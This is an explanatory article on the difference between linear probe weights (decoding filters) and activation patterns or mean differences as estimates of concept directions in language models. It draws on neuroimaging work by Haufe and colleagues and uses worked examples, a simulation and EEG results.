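# Decoder weights and activation patterns as estimates of concept directions

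## What are a concept's weight vector and its activation pattern?

A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers. Researchers often want to know where in those numbers a particular concept lies, such as the truth of a statement or the favourability of a review. They usually assume that the concept corresponds to a direction, which they can estimate in two simple ways. One is to train a classifier to detect the concept and keep its weights, which form the weight vector. The other is to average the numbers over texts that have the concept and subtract the average over texts that lack it. The difference estimates the activation pattern, the direction along which the numbers change when the concept does. Both methods produce a list of the same length, and researchers call either one "the concept direction". The two generally point in different directions, and which one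 a researcher should use depends on the purpose.

### Activations and directions

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the last token's vector after one fixed layer. This vector is the activation, h, also called the hidden state. It consists of d numbers, where d is several thousand.

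Labelled examples specify the concept. Each text gets a label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Sadeghi and Becker use true and false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark for truthfulness, and positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. A small change in what the labels mean can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers on its activations reached 62–75% accuracy when the labels marked a disc as black or white, and 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

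If h is a point in a space of d dimensions, a direction is a vector in that space of which only the orientation counts. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to such directions. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a version in symbols:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_k v_k

Here b is a fixed offset, the v's are nearly orthogonal unit vectors (in the simplest case, one per concept), and each α is the amount of the corresponding concept in the given activation.

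Lee and colleagues trace the idea in language models to 2013, when researchers found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute but predicts little, since finding a direction for one concept in one model does not guarantee finding one for another concept or model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, which is enough for work on a single concept.

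### The probe and its score

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a linear classifier to the activations of each layer, and called these classifiers probes. They compared them to thermometers at many points in a network: a probe has parameters of its own, but fitting it leaves the network untouched. For each activation it yields a score,

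z = wᵀh + b

where w is the weight vector, with one weight for each entry of h. The product wᵀh multiplies every entry by its weight and adds up the results, and the constant b shifts the total. Several thousand numbers become one.

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, turns that score into a probability:

P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of zero means even odds, and a large positive score means near certainty that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, score a film review using six hand-made features. The number of positive words has a weight of 2.5, and the number of negative words has a weight of −5.0. Including the other four features and the constant gives a score of 0.833, or a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

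Jurafsky and Martin interpret each weight as the importance of its feature to the decision. This interpretation is safe, but a large weight on an activation entry doesn't show that the concept is present in that entry. The entries vary together, so some weights serve only to cancel noise.

A probe's high score shows that the network's activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses that information to produce its output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the probe is trained separately, on the activations of a network already trained on its own task.

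### The mean difference, covariance and the Fisher discriminant

The mean difference needs no training at all. If μ₁ is the average activation over the examples with the concept, and μ₀ the average over those without it, then

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This vector runs from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. It does not depend on how widely the examples scatter around those centres.

Variance and covariance measure the scatter. The variance of a number is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two numbers is the average product of their distances from their means: positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For an activation with d entries, all of these values fit into a d × d table, the covariance matrix. The within-class covariance measures distances from the mean of an example's own class,

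Σ_W = (1 − π)Σ₀ + πΣ₁

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes and π is the share of examples that have the concept. The total covariance ignores the labels and measures distances from the overall mean, so it also contains the gap between the classes:

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher asked which direction separates two classes best. As Porter and Narsky recount in *Statistical Analysis Techniques in Particle Physics* (2013), he looked for the w that maximises the ratio

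(wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w)

The top is the squared distance between the average scores of the two classes, and the bottom is the variance of the scores within a class. The ratio is largest for

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

which is the Fisher discriminant, or LDA. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ_W shrinks the parts of Δμ that lie along directions of wide scatter and enlarges, relative to them, the parts that lie along directions of little scatter.

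A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let Δμ = (3, 0), so the class averages differ only in the first entry. Within each class, let both entries have variance 2 and covariance 1. The Fisher discriminant is then (2, −1). Fisher's ratio is 4.5 for the mean difference and 6 for the discriminant. The discriminant is therefore the better classifier, even though it puts weight on the second entry, whose average does not depend on the concept.

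Sadeghi and Becker note that logistic regression and Fisher's formula give the same direction in the limit of unlimited data when both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance. In that case, no other score separates the classes better. Real probes often have fewer labelled examples than entries in h, so the estimated Σ_W has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant λ, the ridge penalty, to its diagonal, which also weakens the correction for covariance.

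### Reading, steering and erasing

Researchers use a direction for three jobs. Reading a concept means measuring how strongly it is present in an activation, with a score such as wᵀh. Steering means changing the model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used choice for v, the mean difference in activations between prompts that express the concept and prompts that do not.

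Erasing a concept means changing the activations so that no linear probe can read it from them any longer. The simplest attempt picks a vector u of length one and removes each activation's component along it:

h → h − (uᵀh)u

The vector u appears twice here. Inside the brackets it determines how much to remove, and outside them it sets the direction the activation moves. These roles can be filled by different vectors, and LEACE, a method that erases a concept with the least possible change to the activations, does not use the same vector for both.

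These jobs are easy to confuse because the same array of numbers can be used for all of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses the example of a study by Arditi and colleagues of how language models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues computed one mean difference. They added it to activations at its full length, and separately scaled it to length one and projected it out. They presented the success of both interventions as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues object only that the two experiments test different claims, because the vector's length matters when it is added but not when it is projected out.

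### A readout and a displacement

A weight vector and a steering vector differ in more than length. A weight vector maps an activation to a number, a readout, whereas a steering vector is the displacement from one activation to another.

Yao and colleagues make this precise by considering a change of coordinates for the activations. If every activation h becomes Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, then a displacement v becomes Av. A weight vector w must become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, to keep its scores the same.

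A change of units is the simplest case. Suppose a researcher records the first entry of every activation in units one tenth the size, so its values grow tenfold. The displacement between any two activations also grows tenfold in that entry, and the weight on the entry must shrink to a tenth to keep the score the same. A displacement of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while a weight vector of (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). The two vectors were identical and now point in quite different directions, although the network has not changed.

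Researchers often standardise activations before they fit a probe, by dividing each entry by its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. To get weights that apply to the original activations, they then divide each weight by the standard deviation of its entry, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). To convert a displacement found among standardised activations, they would instead multiply each entry by its standard deviation.

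Yao and colleagues prove that no rule converts weight vectors into displacements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates. The conversion also requires a way to measure lengths and angles. Adding w directly to h tacitly assumes that the coordinates in which the activations are stored give the right measure. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this addition a type mismatch, valid only if the space is Euclidean.

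Lengths and angles in a trained network's coordinates may still mean something, because its layers compute in those coordinates. Yao and colleagues allow for this possibility. Some changes of coordinates inside the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, leave the network's output unchanged, which makes angles between certain internal vectors meaningless. But these changes don't affect the running sum from which researchers usually take h. The mismatch is therefore a reason to be suspicious of adding w to h, and only experiments can show how much harm it does.

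### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists distinguished the same two objects earlier, in brain recordings. These recordings have many channels, such as EEG electrodes or the small volumes of tissue in an fMRI scan, and each channel mixes the signal of interest with everything else. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish two kinds of model by the direction in which they run.

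A forward model goes from the signal to the data. For one binary concept, in the notation of language models and with the overall mean subtracted from h, it reads

h = ay + ε

where y is the centred label, ε is noise, and a is the activation pattern. The entries of a tell in which channels the signal appears, how strongly, and with which sign. Neuroscientists call the fitting of such a model to known labels encoding. With two classes the pattern is simply the mean difference, since a change of y from absent to present moves the average activation by Δμ.

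A backward model estimates the signal, here the label, from the data: ŷ = wᵀh. Fitting the model is called decoding, and w is called an extraction filter. A probe is a backward model, so its weight vector is a filter. Multiplying a filter by the covariance Σ_h gives the corresponding pattern, up to scale. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies this multiplication to the weights of its classifiers.

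According to Haufe and colleagues, each model suits a different purpose. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which tissue takes part in a function, and only the pattern shows this. An engineer building a communication device for a paralysed patient needs an accurate estimate of what the patient intends, and can use any filter that provides one. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* lists as an advantage of decoders that they can exploit any activity that correlates with a stimulus, even activity that does not encode it.

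That advantage becomes a concern when steering a language model. Adding αw to an activation h, with α > 0, always raises the probe's score, because wᵀ(h + αw) = wᵀh + α‖w‖². But the probe is not part of the network, and the later layers may respond differently to the altered activation. Changing entries that only helped the probe cancel noise may have no effect on the concept, or may disturb something else. Sadeghi and Becker observe that steering methods nevertheless often reuse a probe's direction. They ask whether the direction that reads a concept best also steers it best, which the definition of a probe does not guarantee.

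## Why do decoder weights depend on noise, and how does the covariance recover the pattern?

A decoder's weights amplify the signal of interest and cancel whatever else the recording contains. If they only had to amplify the signal, the best weights would be the activation pattern itself. Cancelling the noise makes the weights differ from the pattern, sometimes greatly, and the size of the difference depends on how the noise in different channels varies together. The covariance matrix describes this shared variation, so it can be used to recover the pattern from the weights.

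### A channel that holds only noise

Haufe and colleagues start with a recording that has two channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal s, such as the presence or absence of an experimental condition, along with a strong distractor d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the distractor:

h₁ = s + d

h₂ = d

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 leaves exactly s, so the best decoder is w = (1, −1). The two weights have equal magnitude, although only one channel contains the signal. Someone who took large weights as a sign of the signal would wrongly conclude that both channels contain it. The nonzero weights show only that at least one channel does.

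Statisticians call a channel like h₂ a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the target, but it improves the prediction because it is related to something that obscures the target. The term is old: *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) cites literature going back to 1941. It also solves the example for arbitrary strengths. If h₁ = a₁s + k₁d and h₂ = k₂d, the decoder that recovers s is

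w = (1/a₁, −k₁/(a₁k₂))

The second weight grows as k₂ shrinks, because a fainter copy of the distractor must be amplified more to cancel the distractor in channel 1. A channel that contains little of the distractor and none of the signal can therefore have the largest weight.

Suppressors are also common outside the laboratory. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a good diagnostic model corrects for this by putting a weight on age. Haufe and colleagues give a similar example in time instead of space. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may compare activity before and after the stimulus. It then gives the earlier interval a large weight, although that interval cannot contain a response to the stimulus.

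### A worked example

In the first example the decoder removes the noise completely, which rarely happens in practice. Haufe and colleagues' next example is more realistic. The two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the mean difference is

Δμ = (3, 0)

Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ_W, with rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Channel 2 averages zero in both classes, so it contains no information about the class by itself. Its noise is smaller than channel 1's, and the noise in the two channels has a correlation of −0.77.

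The Fisher discriminant requires the inverse of Σ_W. The determinant is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, and the inverse has rows (0.15, 0.30)/0.063 and (0.30, 1.02)/0.063. Multiplying it by Δμ gives

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = (0.45, 0.90)/0.063 = (7.14, 14.29) ∝ (1, 2)

The filter gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The angle between the filter and the mean difference is 63 degrees.

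A comparison of three filters shows that the extra weight helps separate the classes. Separation is the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores within a class. The error rate assumes equally common classes and a threshold halfway between their average scores.

| Filter | Gap | Standard deviation | Separation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 only, (1, 0) | 3 | 1.01 | 2.97 | 7% |
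| Channel 2 only, (0, 1) | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 50% |
| Fisher discriminant, (1, 2) | 3 | 0.65 | 4.63 | 1% |

Adding channel 2 to the decoder leaves the gap at 3 and narrows the spread. Its weight of 2 comes from predicting the noise in channel 1 from the reading of channel 2. The slope of the best prediction is their covariance divided by the variance of channel 2, or −0.30/0.15 = −2, so the noise in channel 1 is on average −2 times the reading of channel 2. Adding 2h₂ to h₁ removes this predictable part and reduces the variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The calculation uses only one fact about the signal, which is that it is absent from channel 2.

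Within each class, the points vary most along the direction (1, −0.31), with a variance of 1.11, and very little at right angles to it, with a variance of 0.06. The mean difference is only 17 degrees from this noisy direction, but the filter (1, 2) is 81 degrees from it, so the filter keeps most of the noise out of the score.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the weights for any noise of this kind. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two channels, and c is its correlation, the optimal weights are proportional to

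(1, −c s₁/s₂)

With uncorrelated noise, the second weight is zero. If the correlation in the worked example were +0.77 instead of −0.77, the class means would stay the same, but the filter would change from (1, 2) to (1, −2), a rotation of 127 degrees. Two laboratories that record the same signal under different noise could therefore publish weight maps that are both optimal but point in largely opposite directions.

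### From the weights back to the pattern

Haufe and colleagues recover the pattern by asking which forward model belongs to a given decoder. Suppose the decoder's output is ŝ = wᵀh, and all averages have been subtracted. They look for a model of the recording in the form

h = aŝ + ε

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the output ŝ. This condition ensures that everything in the data that varies linearly with the output goes into the term aŝ. Their Theorem 1 establishes that every linear decoder with linearly independent outputs has exactly one such model, with the pattern

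A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

Here Σ_x is the covariance of the data, which is Σ_h in the notation of language models. W contains one filter per column, for decoders that extract several signals at once, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance of their outputs. For a single filter, Σ_ŝ is just a number, and the formula becomes

a = Σ_h w / Var(ŝ)

The proof for one filter takes a few lines. Multiply both sides of h = aŝ + ε by ŝ and average over all examples. The term with ε disappears, since ε and ŝ are uncorrelated, leaving

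E[hŝ] = a Var(ŝ)

Because ŝ = hᵀw, the left side is E[hhᵀ]w = Σ_h w. Dividing by Var(ŝ) gives the theorem. Conversely, if we define a by this formula and let ε be the rest of the data, then ε is uncorrelated with ŝ, so the model always exists. The proof does not require Gaussian noise or a good decoder.

The formula is also that of an ordinary regression predicting each channel from the decoder's output ŝ, whereas the decoder itself predicts the label from the channels. Entry j of a is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of channel j against ŝ. Haufe and colleagues credit this approach to earlier work by Parra and colleagues and show that it gives the same result as their own theorem.

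In the worked example, the total covariance differs from Σ_W only in the first entry, where the gap between the classes adds 2.25 to the variance. Σ_h therefore has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). With w = (1, 2), the covariance of each channel with the output is

channel 1: 1 × 3.27 + 2 × (−0.30) = 2.67

channel 2: 1 × (−0.30) + 2 × 0.15 = 0

Channel 2's own weight contributes +0.30 to its covariance with the output. Channel 2 also tends to fall when channel 1 rises, which contributes −0.30. These cancel, so channel 2 is uncorrelated with the output despite its large weight. The two channels' covariances with the output are therefore (2.67, 0). Dividing them by the output's variance, also 2.67, gives the pattern a = (1, 0), which points in the direction of Δμ. Using Σ_W instead gives (0.42, 0), which has the same direction.

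The formula also works for the heartbeat example. The decoder (1, −1) outputs the signal s. If s is uncorrelated with the distractor, its covariance is Var(s) with channel 1 and zero with channel 2.

The covariance is essential for recovering the patterns when a decoder has fewer outputs than channels. If the decoder extracted as many independent signals as there are channels, the patterns would be the columns of the transposed inverse of W. With fewer outputs, W has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse, a standard generalisation for matrices that cannot be inverted, cannot correct for noise when there is a single filter w. It equals w/‖w‖², which is the same filter at a different length and contains no information about the noise.

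Multiplying by the covariance also resolves the mismatch of types that makes it questionable to add a weight vector to an activation. When a change of coordinates turns every h into Bh, the weight vector becomes B⁻ᵀw and the covariance becomes BΣ_hBᵀ. Their product is then

BΣ_hBᵀB⁻ᵀw = B(Σ_h w)

The pattern transforms like a displacement when the coordinates change, because it is computed using the data's covariance, which changes with the coordinates. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction between filters and patterns to concept directions in neural networks. It proves that patterns are robust to noise and to rescaling of the features, whereas filters can diverge under both.

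According to Haufe and colleagues, one can read the filter as a pattern without the correction only if the channels are uncorrelated, which hardly ever happens in brain recordings. Strictly, the channels would also need equal variances, since the formula multiplies each weight by the variance of its channel. The general condition is that w is an eigenvector of Σ_h, meaning that multiplying w by Σ_h changes its scale but not its direction.

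### Why the Fisher discriminant gives back the mean difference

The recovery of Δμ in the worked example does not depend on its particular numbers. For the Fisher discriminant w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, multiplying by the within-class covariance obviously returns the mean difference:

Σ_W w = Σ_WΣ_W⁻¹Δμ = Δμ

The theorem, however, uses the covariance of all the data, which includes the gap between the classes. That this makes no difference to the direction follows from the identity

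Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

where π is the share of examples with the concept. To derive it, split each example's distance from the overall mean into its distance from the mean of its own class and the distance of that class mean from the overall mean. The latter is (1 − π)Δμ for examples with the concept and −πΔμ for examples without it. The two parts are uncorrelated, because distances from a class mean average to zero within the class. The first part contributes Σ_W to the covariance. The second contributes ΔμΔμᵀ times

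π(1 − π)² + (1 − π)π² = π(1 − π)

Applying the identity to the Fisher discriminant gives

Σ_h w = Δμ + π(1 − π)Δμ(ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) = (1 + π(1 − π)D²)Δμ

where D² = ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ is the square of the separation. Everything in front of Δμ is a positive number, so the direction is that of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker use this equation to explain why reading and steering might favour different directions in a language model. In the worked example, D² is 21.4 and the classes are equally common, which makes the factor 6.36, and this is indeed the ratio of 2.67 to 0.42.

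Conversely, since Σ_h w points along Δμ, Σ_h⁻¹Δμ points along w, so a researcher can build the Fisher discriminant from either covariance. In their appendix on the Fisher discriminant, Haufe and colleagues write Σ_x for the covariance that the classes share, though in their theorem Σ_x is the total covariance. The double use is confusing, but because of the identity it does not affect the pattern's direction.

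The two covariances are not always interchangeable. Suppose the signal s in the heartbeat example is the class label. Within a class, s is constant, so the channels differ only by a constant. Σ_W then has no inverse, and multiplying it by the perfect decoder (1, −1) gives (0, 0) because the decoder's output does not vary within a class. The total covariance still gives the right answer, (Var(s), 0).

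Sadeghi and Becker show that when a language-model probe has fewer training examples than the activation has entries, the regularised discriminant similarly approaches the part of Δμ orthogonal to every direction in which the examples vary within their classes, as the ridge penalty shrinks towards zero. The total covariance of these examples is then a safer choice than the estimated Σ_W, because multiplying this direction by Σ_W gives zero, while multiplying it by the total covariance gives Δμ, through the second term of the identity.

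Another common decoder, least squares, fits a straight-line prediction of the label by minimising the squared errors. Its weights are

w = Σ_h⁻¹Cov(h, y)

where Cov(h, y) lists the covariance of each entry of h with the label. Multiplying by Σ_h cancels the inverse and leaves Cov(h, y) exactly. For a label that is 0 or 1,

Cov(h, y) = π(1 − π)Δμ

so the result is the mean difference again, for classes of any shape. In the worked example, Cov(h, y) is (0.75, 0) and the least-squares weights are (0.28, 0.56), which is the direction (1, 2). *Navigating Neural Space* likewise proves that for binary labels the pattern equals the difference of the class means.

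Each entry of Cov(h, y) involves only one channel, so a researcher could compute it without a decoder. Haufe and colleagues conclude that although least squares and the Fisher discriminant predict the label better than any single channel does, their patterns contain nothing that a channel-by-channel analysis would have missed. With known labels, someone who wants the pattern can just subtract one class average from the other. The theorem is more useful when a researcher has no labels, as when an algorithm splits a recording into unknown sources, or has only an already fitted decoder.

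### What fails for a logistic probe

A logistic probe has the same direction as the Fisher discriminant when the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, but not in general. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (Mauri, Cerri and colleagues, 2023) builds a forward model of brain scans with Gaussian noise and inverts it with Bayes' rule. The result is a logistic classifier whose weights are the inverse noise covariance times the pattern, as in Fisher's formula. The log-odds of the two classes contain one quadratic term in h for each class. These terms cancel when the covariances are equal, leaving a linear score. Otherwise a quadratic term remains, and no linear probe can reproduce the true log-odds. Logistic regression then fits a linear approximation, which need not be the Fisher discriminant.

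To see what this does to the pattern, consider the condition that an unpenalised logistic probe satisfies when training has finished. Its errors, y − p, where p is the predicted probability, are uncorrelated with every entry of h. This means that

Cov(h, p) = Cov(h, y) = π(1 − π)Δμ

The covariance of the activations with the probe's probabilities thus gives the mean difference for any distribution. But the activation pattern uses the covariance with the score z, and the probability is an S-shaped function of z. When the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, the average activation moves along a straight line as z rises, so the shape of the S doesn't matter, though it can for other distributions.

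Suppose, as an invented example, that the activations (−1, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 1) are equally common, and that the concept is present in 50%, 75% and 90% of their occurrences, respectively. The odds are then 1, 3 and 9, so the log-odds rise in equal steps with the first entry, and logistic regression fits them perfectly with w = (1.10, 0). The two entries of h are uncorrelated, so Σ_h w also points along (1, 0). But the mean difference between the classes is (0.66, −0.16), which is 14 degrees away, because the second entry's average also differs between the classes and the recovered pattern does not include that difference. With a least-squares probe on the same data, Σ_h w would point exactly along the mean difference.

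Having few examples causes a further problem. When activations have more entries than there are examples, a plane typically separates the training classes completely. The unpenalised logistic loss then has no minimum, and the weights grow without limit. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty goes to zero, the direction of the weights tends towards the one with the largest margin, the widest empty gap between the classes. The examples nearest to the gap determine this direction, whereas the class means depend on all examples equally.

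Haufe and colleagues therefore claim that the pattern exactly equals the channel-by-channel covariance only for least squares, not for other losses or for decoders with a penalty such as ridge. How much this matters for trained networks is an empirical question, but the penalised logistic probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, at least, had patterns almost identical to their mean differences. The theorem still holds for all of these probes, but it describes how the activations vary with the probe's score, which may differ from how they vary with the label.

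### A simulated recording with a known pattern

Haufe and colleagues tested the transformation on a simulated recording, where the true answer is known. The recording had 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared as two blobs of opposite sign, in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor overlapped the signal in the upper left and also appeared in the upper right, where there was no signal. The time course of the signal was the class label, −1 or +1, plus random noise. The signal contributed 10% of the data, the distractor 60%, and Gaussian noise with a randomly drawn covariance the remaining 30%.

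They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 samples and a new noise covariance, and fitted logistic regression to each dataset without a penalty, with an L1 penalty, and with an L2 (ridge) penalty. The L1 penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights and pushes many of them to zero, while the L2 penalty is on the sum of their squares. They then measured how well each set of weights, and the pattern computed from it, correlated with the true pattern of the signal.

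The unpenalised filter reached a correlation of only 0.44, compared with 0.65 with the L1 penalty and 0.76 with the L2 penalty. The patterns computed from these three filters all reached between 0.96 and 0.99. Every type of filter put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, because the decoder needs those weights to cancel the distractor in the upper left. The weights recurred across datasets, so a significance test would have confirmed that they were nonzero, but not that the corner contained any signal.

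Covariance and correlation with the label can both be computed for each channel without a decoder. Covariance scored in the same range as the patterns, 0.96 to 0.99, but correlation reached only 0.87. Correlation divides by the channel's standard deviation, and the distractor made the upper left channels so variable that the signal there almost vanished from the map, even though the signal was equally strong in both of its corners.

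The simulation favoured patterns in some respects. The data followed the linear forward model by construction, and 1,000 samples are enough to estimate the covariance of 64 channels well. The filters varied much more across datasets than the patterns did, but an optimal filter should change with the noise covariance, which also differed between datasets. Haufe and colleagues say that in their experience filters also differ considerably between datasets from the same person in the same session, while patterns stay fairly stable. They therefore think it is better to average patterns than filters across datasets.

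### Fitting sources to a real EEG

The true pattern is unknown in real recordings, but with EEG we can check an estimate against the physics of the head. Electric currents in the brain spread out on their way to the scalp, so a small source produces a smooth map of voltages with a predictable shape. If a vector of channel values shows how a source appears at the electrodes, a single small source, called a dipole, should be able to reproduce it.

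Haufe and colleagues used five minutes of EEG from 59 electrodes, recorded while a person sat relaxed with closed eyes in a parked car. Without using labels, they extracted five components with a strong alpha rhythm, a brain oscillation between 8 and 13 cycles per second. They then searched for the dipole that best explained each component's pattern and did the same for its filter.

The patterns matched the voltages of their fitted dipoles with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. These dipoles lay in central and occipital areas, where earlier research had located the rhythms of the motor and visual systems. The filters matched theirs with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. The dipoles fitted to the filters all lay at the surface of the brain, and they would have ended up in the skull or skin if the model had allowed it. Haufe and colleagues had expected this failure, since there is no physical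 reason for a filter to look like a voltage map, and they fitted dipoles to the filters only as a demonstration.

Filters and patterns differed less in a study that combined brain scans of an anaesthetised macaque with recordings from an electrode in its visual cortex. Both had their largest values near the electrode and at a delay of about five seconds, the usual lag of blood flow behind neural activity, so a researcher could have found roughly the right location from the filter alone. But the filters were noisy, whereas the patterns had the smooth shape expected of blood flow.

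Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that this may happen often and that the original examples are special cases with a weak signal. They took recordings from electrodes implanted in an epilepsy patient at rest, divided them into two fictitious conditions, and added an artificial signal to one, varying its strength and the number of channels it affected. They then trained two types of classifier, including a support vector machine, which looks for the direction with the largest margin. The weights resembled the signal well when it was strong and spread over many channels. Channels without a signal ranked high mainly when the signal was weak, and in most cases they rarely reached the top ten.

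The type of classifier explains at least part of the disagreement. Making a signal stronger does not turn the Fisher discriminant towards the pattern. If Δμ in the worked example grew from (3, 0) to (30, 0), the optimal weights would still be proportional to (1, 2). A largest-margin direction, however, follows the line between the nearest points of the two clouds, where a point can be an example or a mixture of examples. When the clouds are far apart compared with their width, that line is almost parallel to the one between their centres. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda published no patterns for their data, so their experiment does not compare the two kinds of map. They conclude that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal, but that it is hard to tell whether they do in a given dataset.

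### The limits of a recovered pattern

A pattern's accuracy depends on the decoder output used to compute it. If noise remains in that output, channels that contain the noise will vary with the output and appear in the pattern. In the worked example, a poor decoder that reads only channel 1 yields the pattern direction (3.27, −0.30). This is only five degrees off, but it assigns some of the signal to channel 2, which has none. A decoder that reads only channel 2 performs at chance, and its pattern, (−0.30, 0.15), points mostly away from the true one. The theorem holds in both cases, since the noise does vary with these outputs. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking the decoder's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern. Even an accurate decoder cannot separate the concept from others that occur with it, because they also vary with the decoder's output.

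A penalty doesn't make the filter itself interpretable either. Researchers often prefer sparse filters, with few nonzero weights, because they seem to single out the channels that matter. But if channel 1 contains only the signal, and channel 2 contains the signal plus noise, the best filter is (1, 0), while the pattern is (1, 1). The filter omits channel 2 even though it contains the signal at full strength. In the heartbeat example, the signal occupies only one channel, but the filter needs two. Penalties remain useful for decoding when data are scarce, and a better decoder gives a better pattern. Someone who believes that the signal itself occupies few channels should put the penalty on the pattern, in the regression that predicts the channels from the output. In the simulation, this produced slightly sparser patterns of about the same quality.

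Mauri and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The pattern depends on the weights only through the decoder's output, so two decoders with the same output have the same pattern, no matter which channels they use. To show this, they trained two decoders to predict age from 2,600 brain scans. One could use only a box-shaped region around the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, and the other could use only one hemisphere. Both had average errors within 6% of an unrestricted decoder's. Their patterns looked very similar and covered the whole brain, including the regions each decoder couldn't use.

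This suits Haufe and colleagues' purpose, since ageing does change the whole brain, whichever part a decoder uses. But it is a mistake to present the pattern as an explanation of how the decoder makes its predictions. Wilming and colleagues analysed measures that come closer to such an explanation. One records how much the predictions worsen when a channel's weight is set to zero, and another how much they worsen when the channel's values are shuffled across examples. Both give the suppressor some importance whenever the noise is correlated, while the pattern gives it exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues count this against the two measures, because they define an important feature as one that is statistically related to the target. The measures are right about what the decoder needs, though, since the error rate in the worked example rises from 1% to 7% without channel 2.

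## How far apart are probe weights and mean differences in trained networks?

Researchers have measured angles of about 8 to 77 degrees between a probe's weights and the mean difference in language models. Much of this range probably comes from how they fitted the probes. The penalty, the number of examples and the scaling of the activations can all change the angle, even for the same network and concept.

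### Two measurements that disagree

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas probed activations from a model's written step-by-step reasoning. They took the activation at one token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the model answered the same question directly. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the direct answer was then correct and "failed" if it was not. They trained 150 probes to predict this label, one for each combination of 25 reasoning tasks, three layers and two models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). At the middle of the three layers, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen.

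The comparison used the cosines between each probe's weight vector w, its activation pattern Σ_h w and the mean difference Δμ. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The pattern and the mean difference had a median cosine of 0.99 in both models. The weights and the pattern had a median cosine of only 0.30 in Llama (73 degrees) and 0.23 in Qwen (77 degrees). Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the weights were still far closer to the pattern than a random direction would be.

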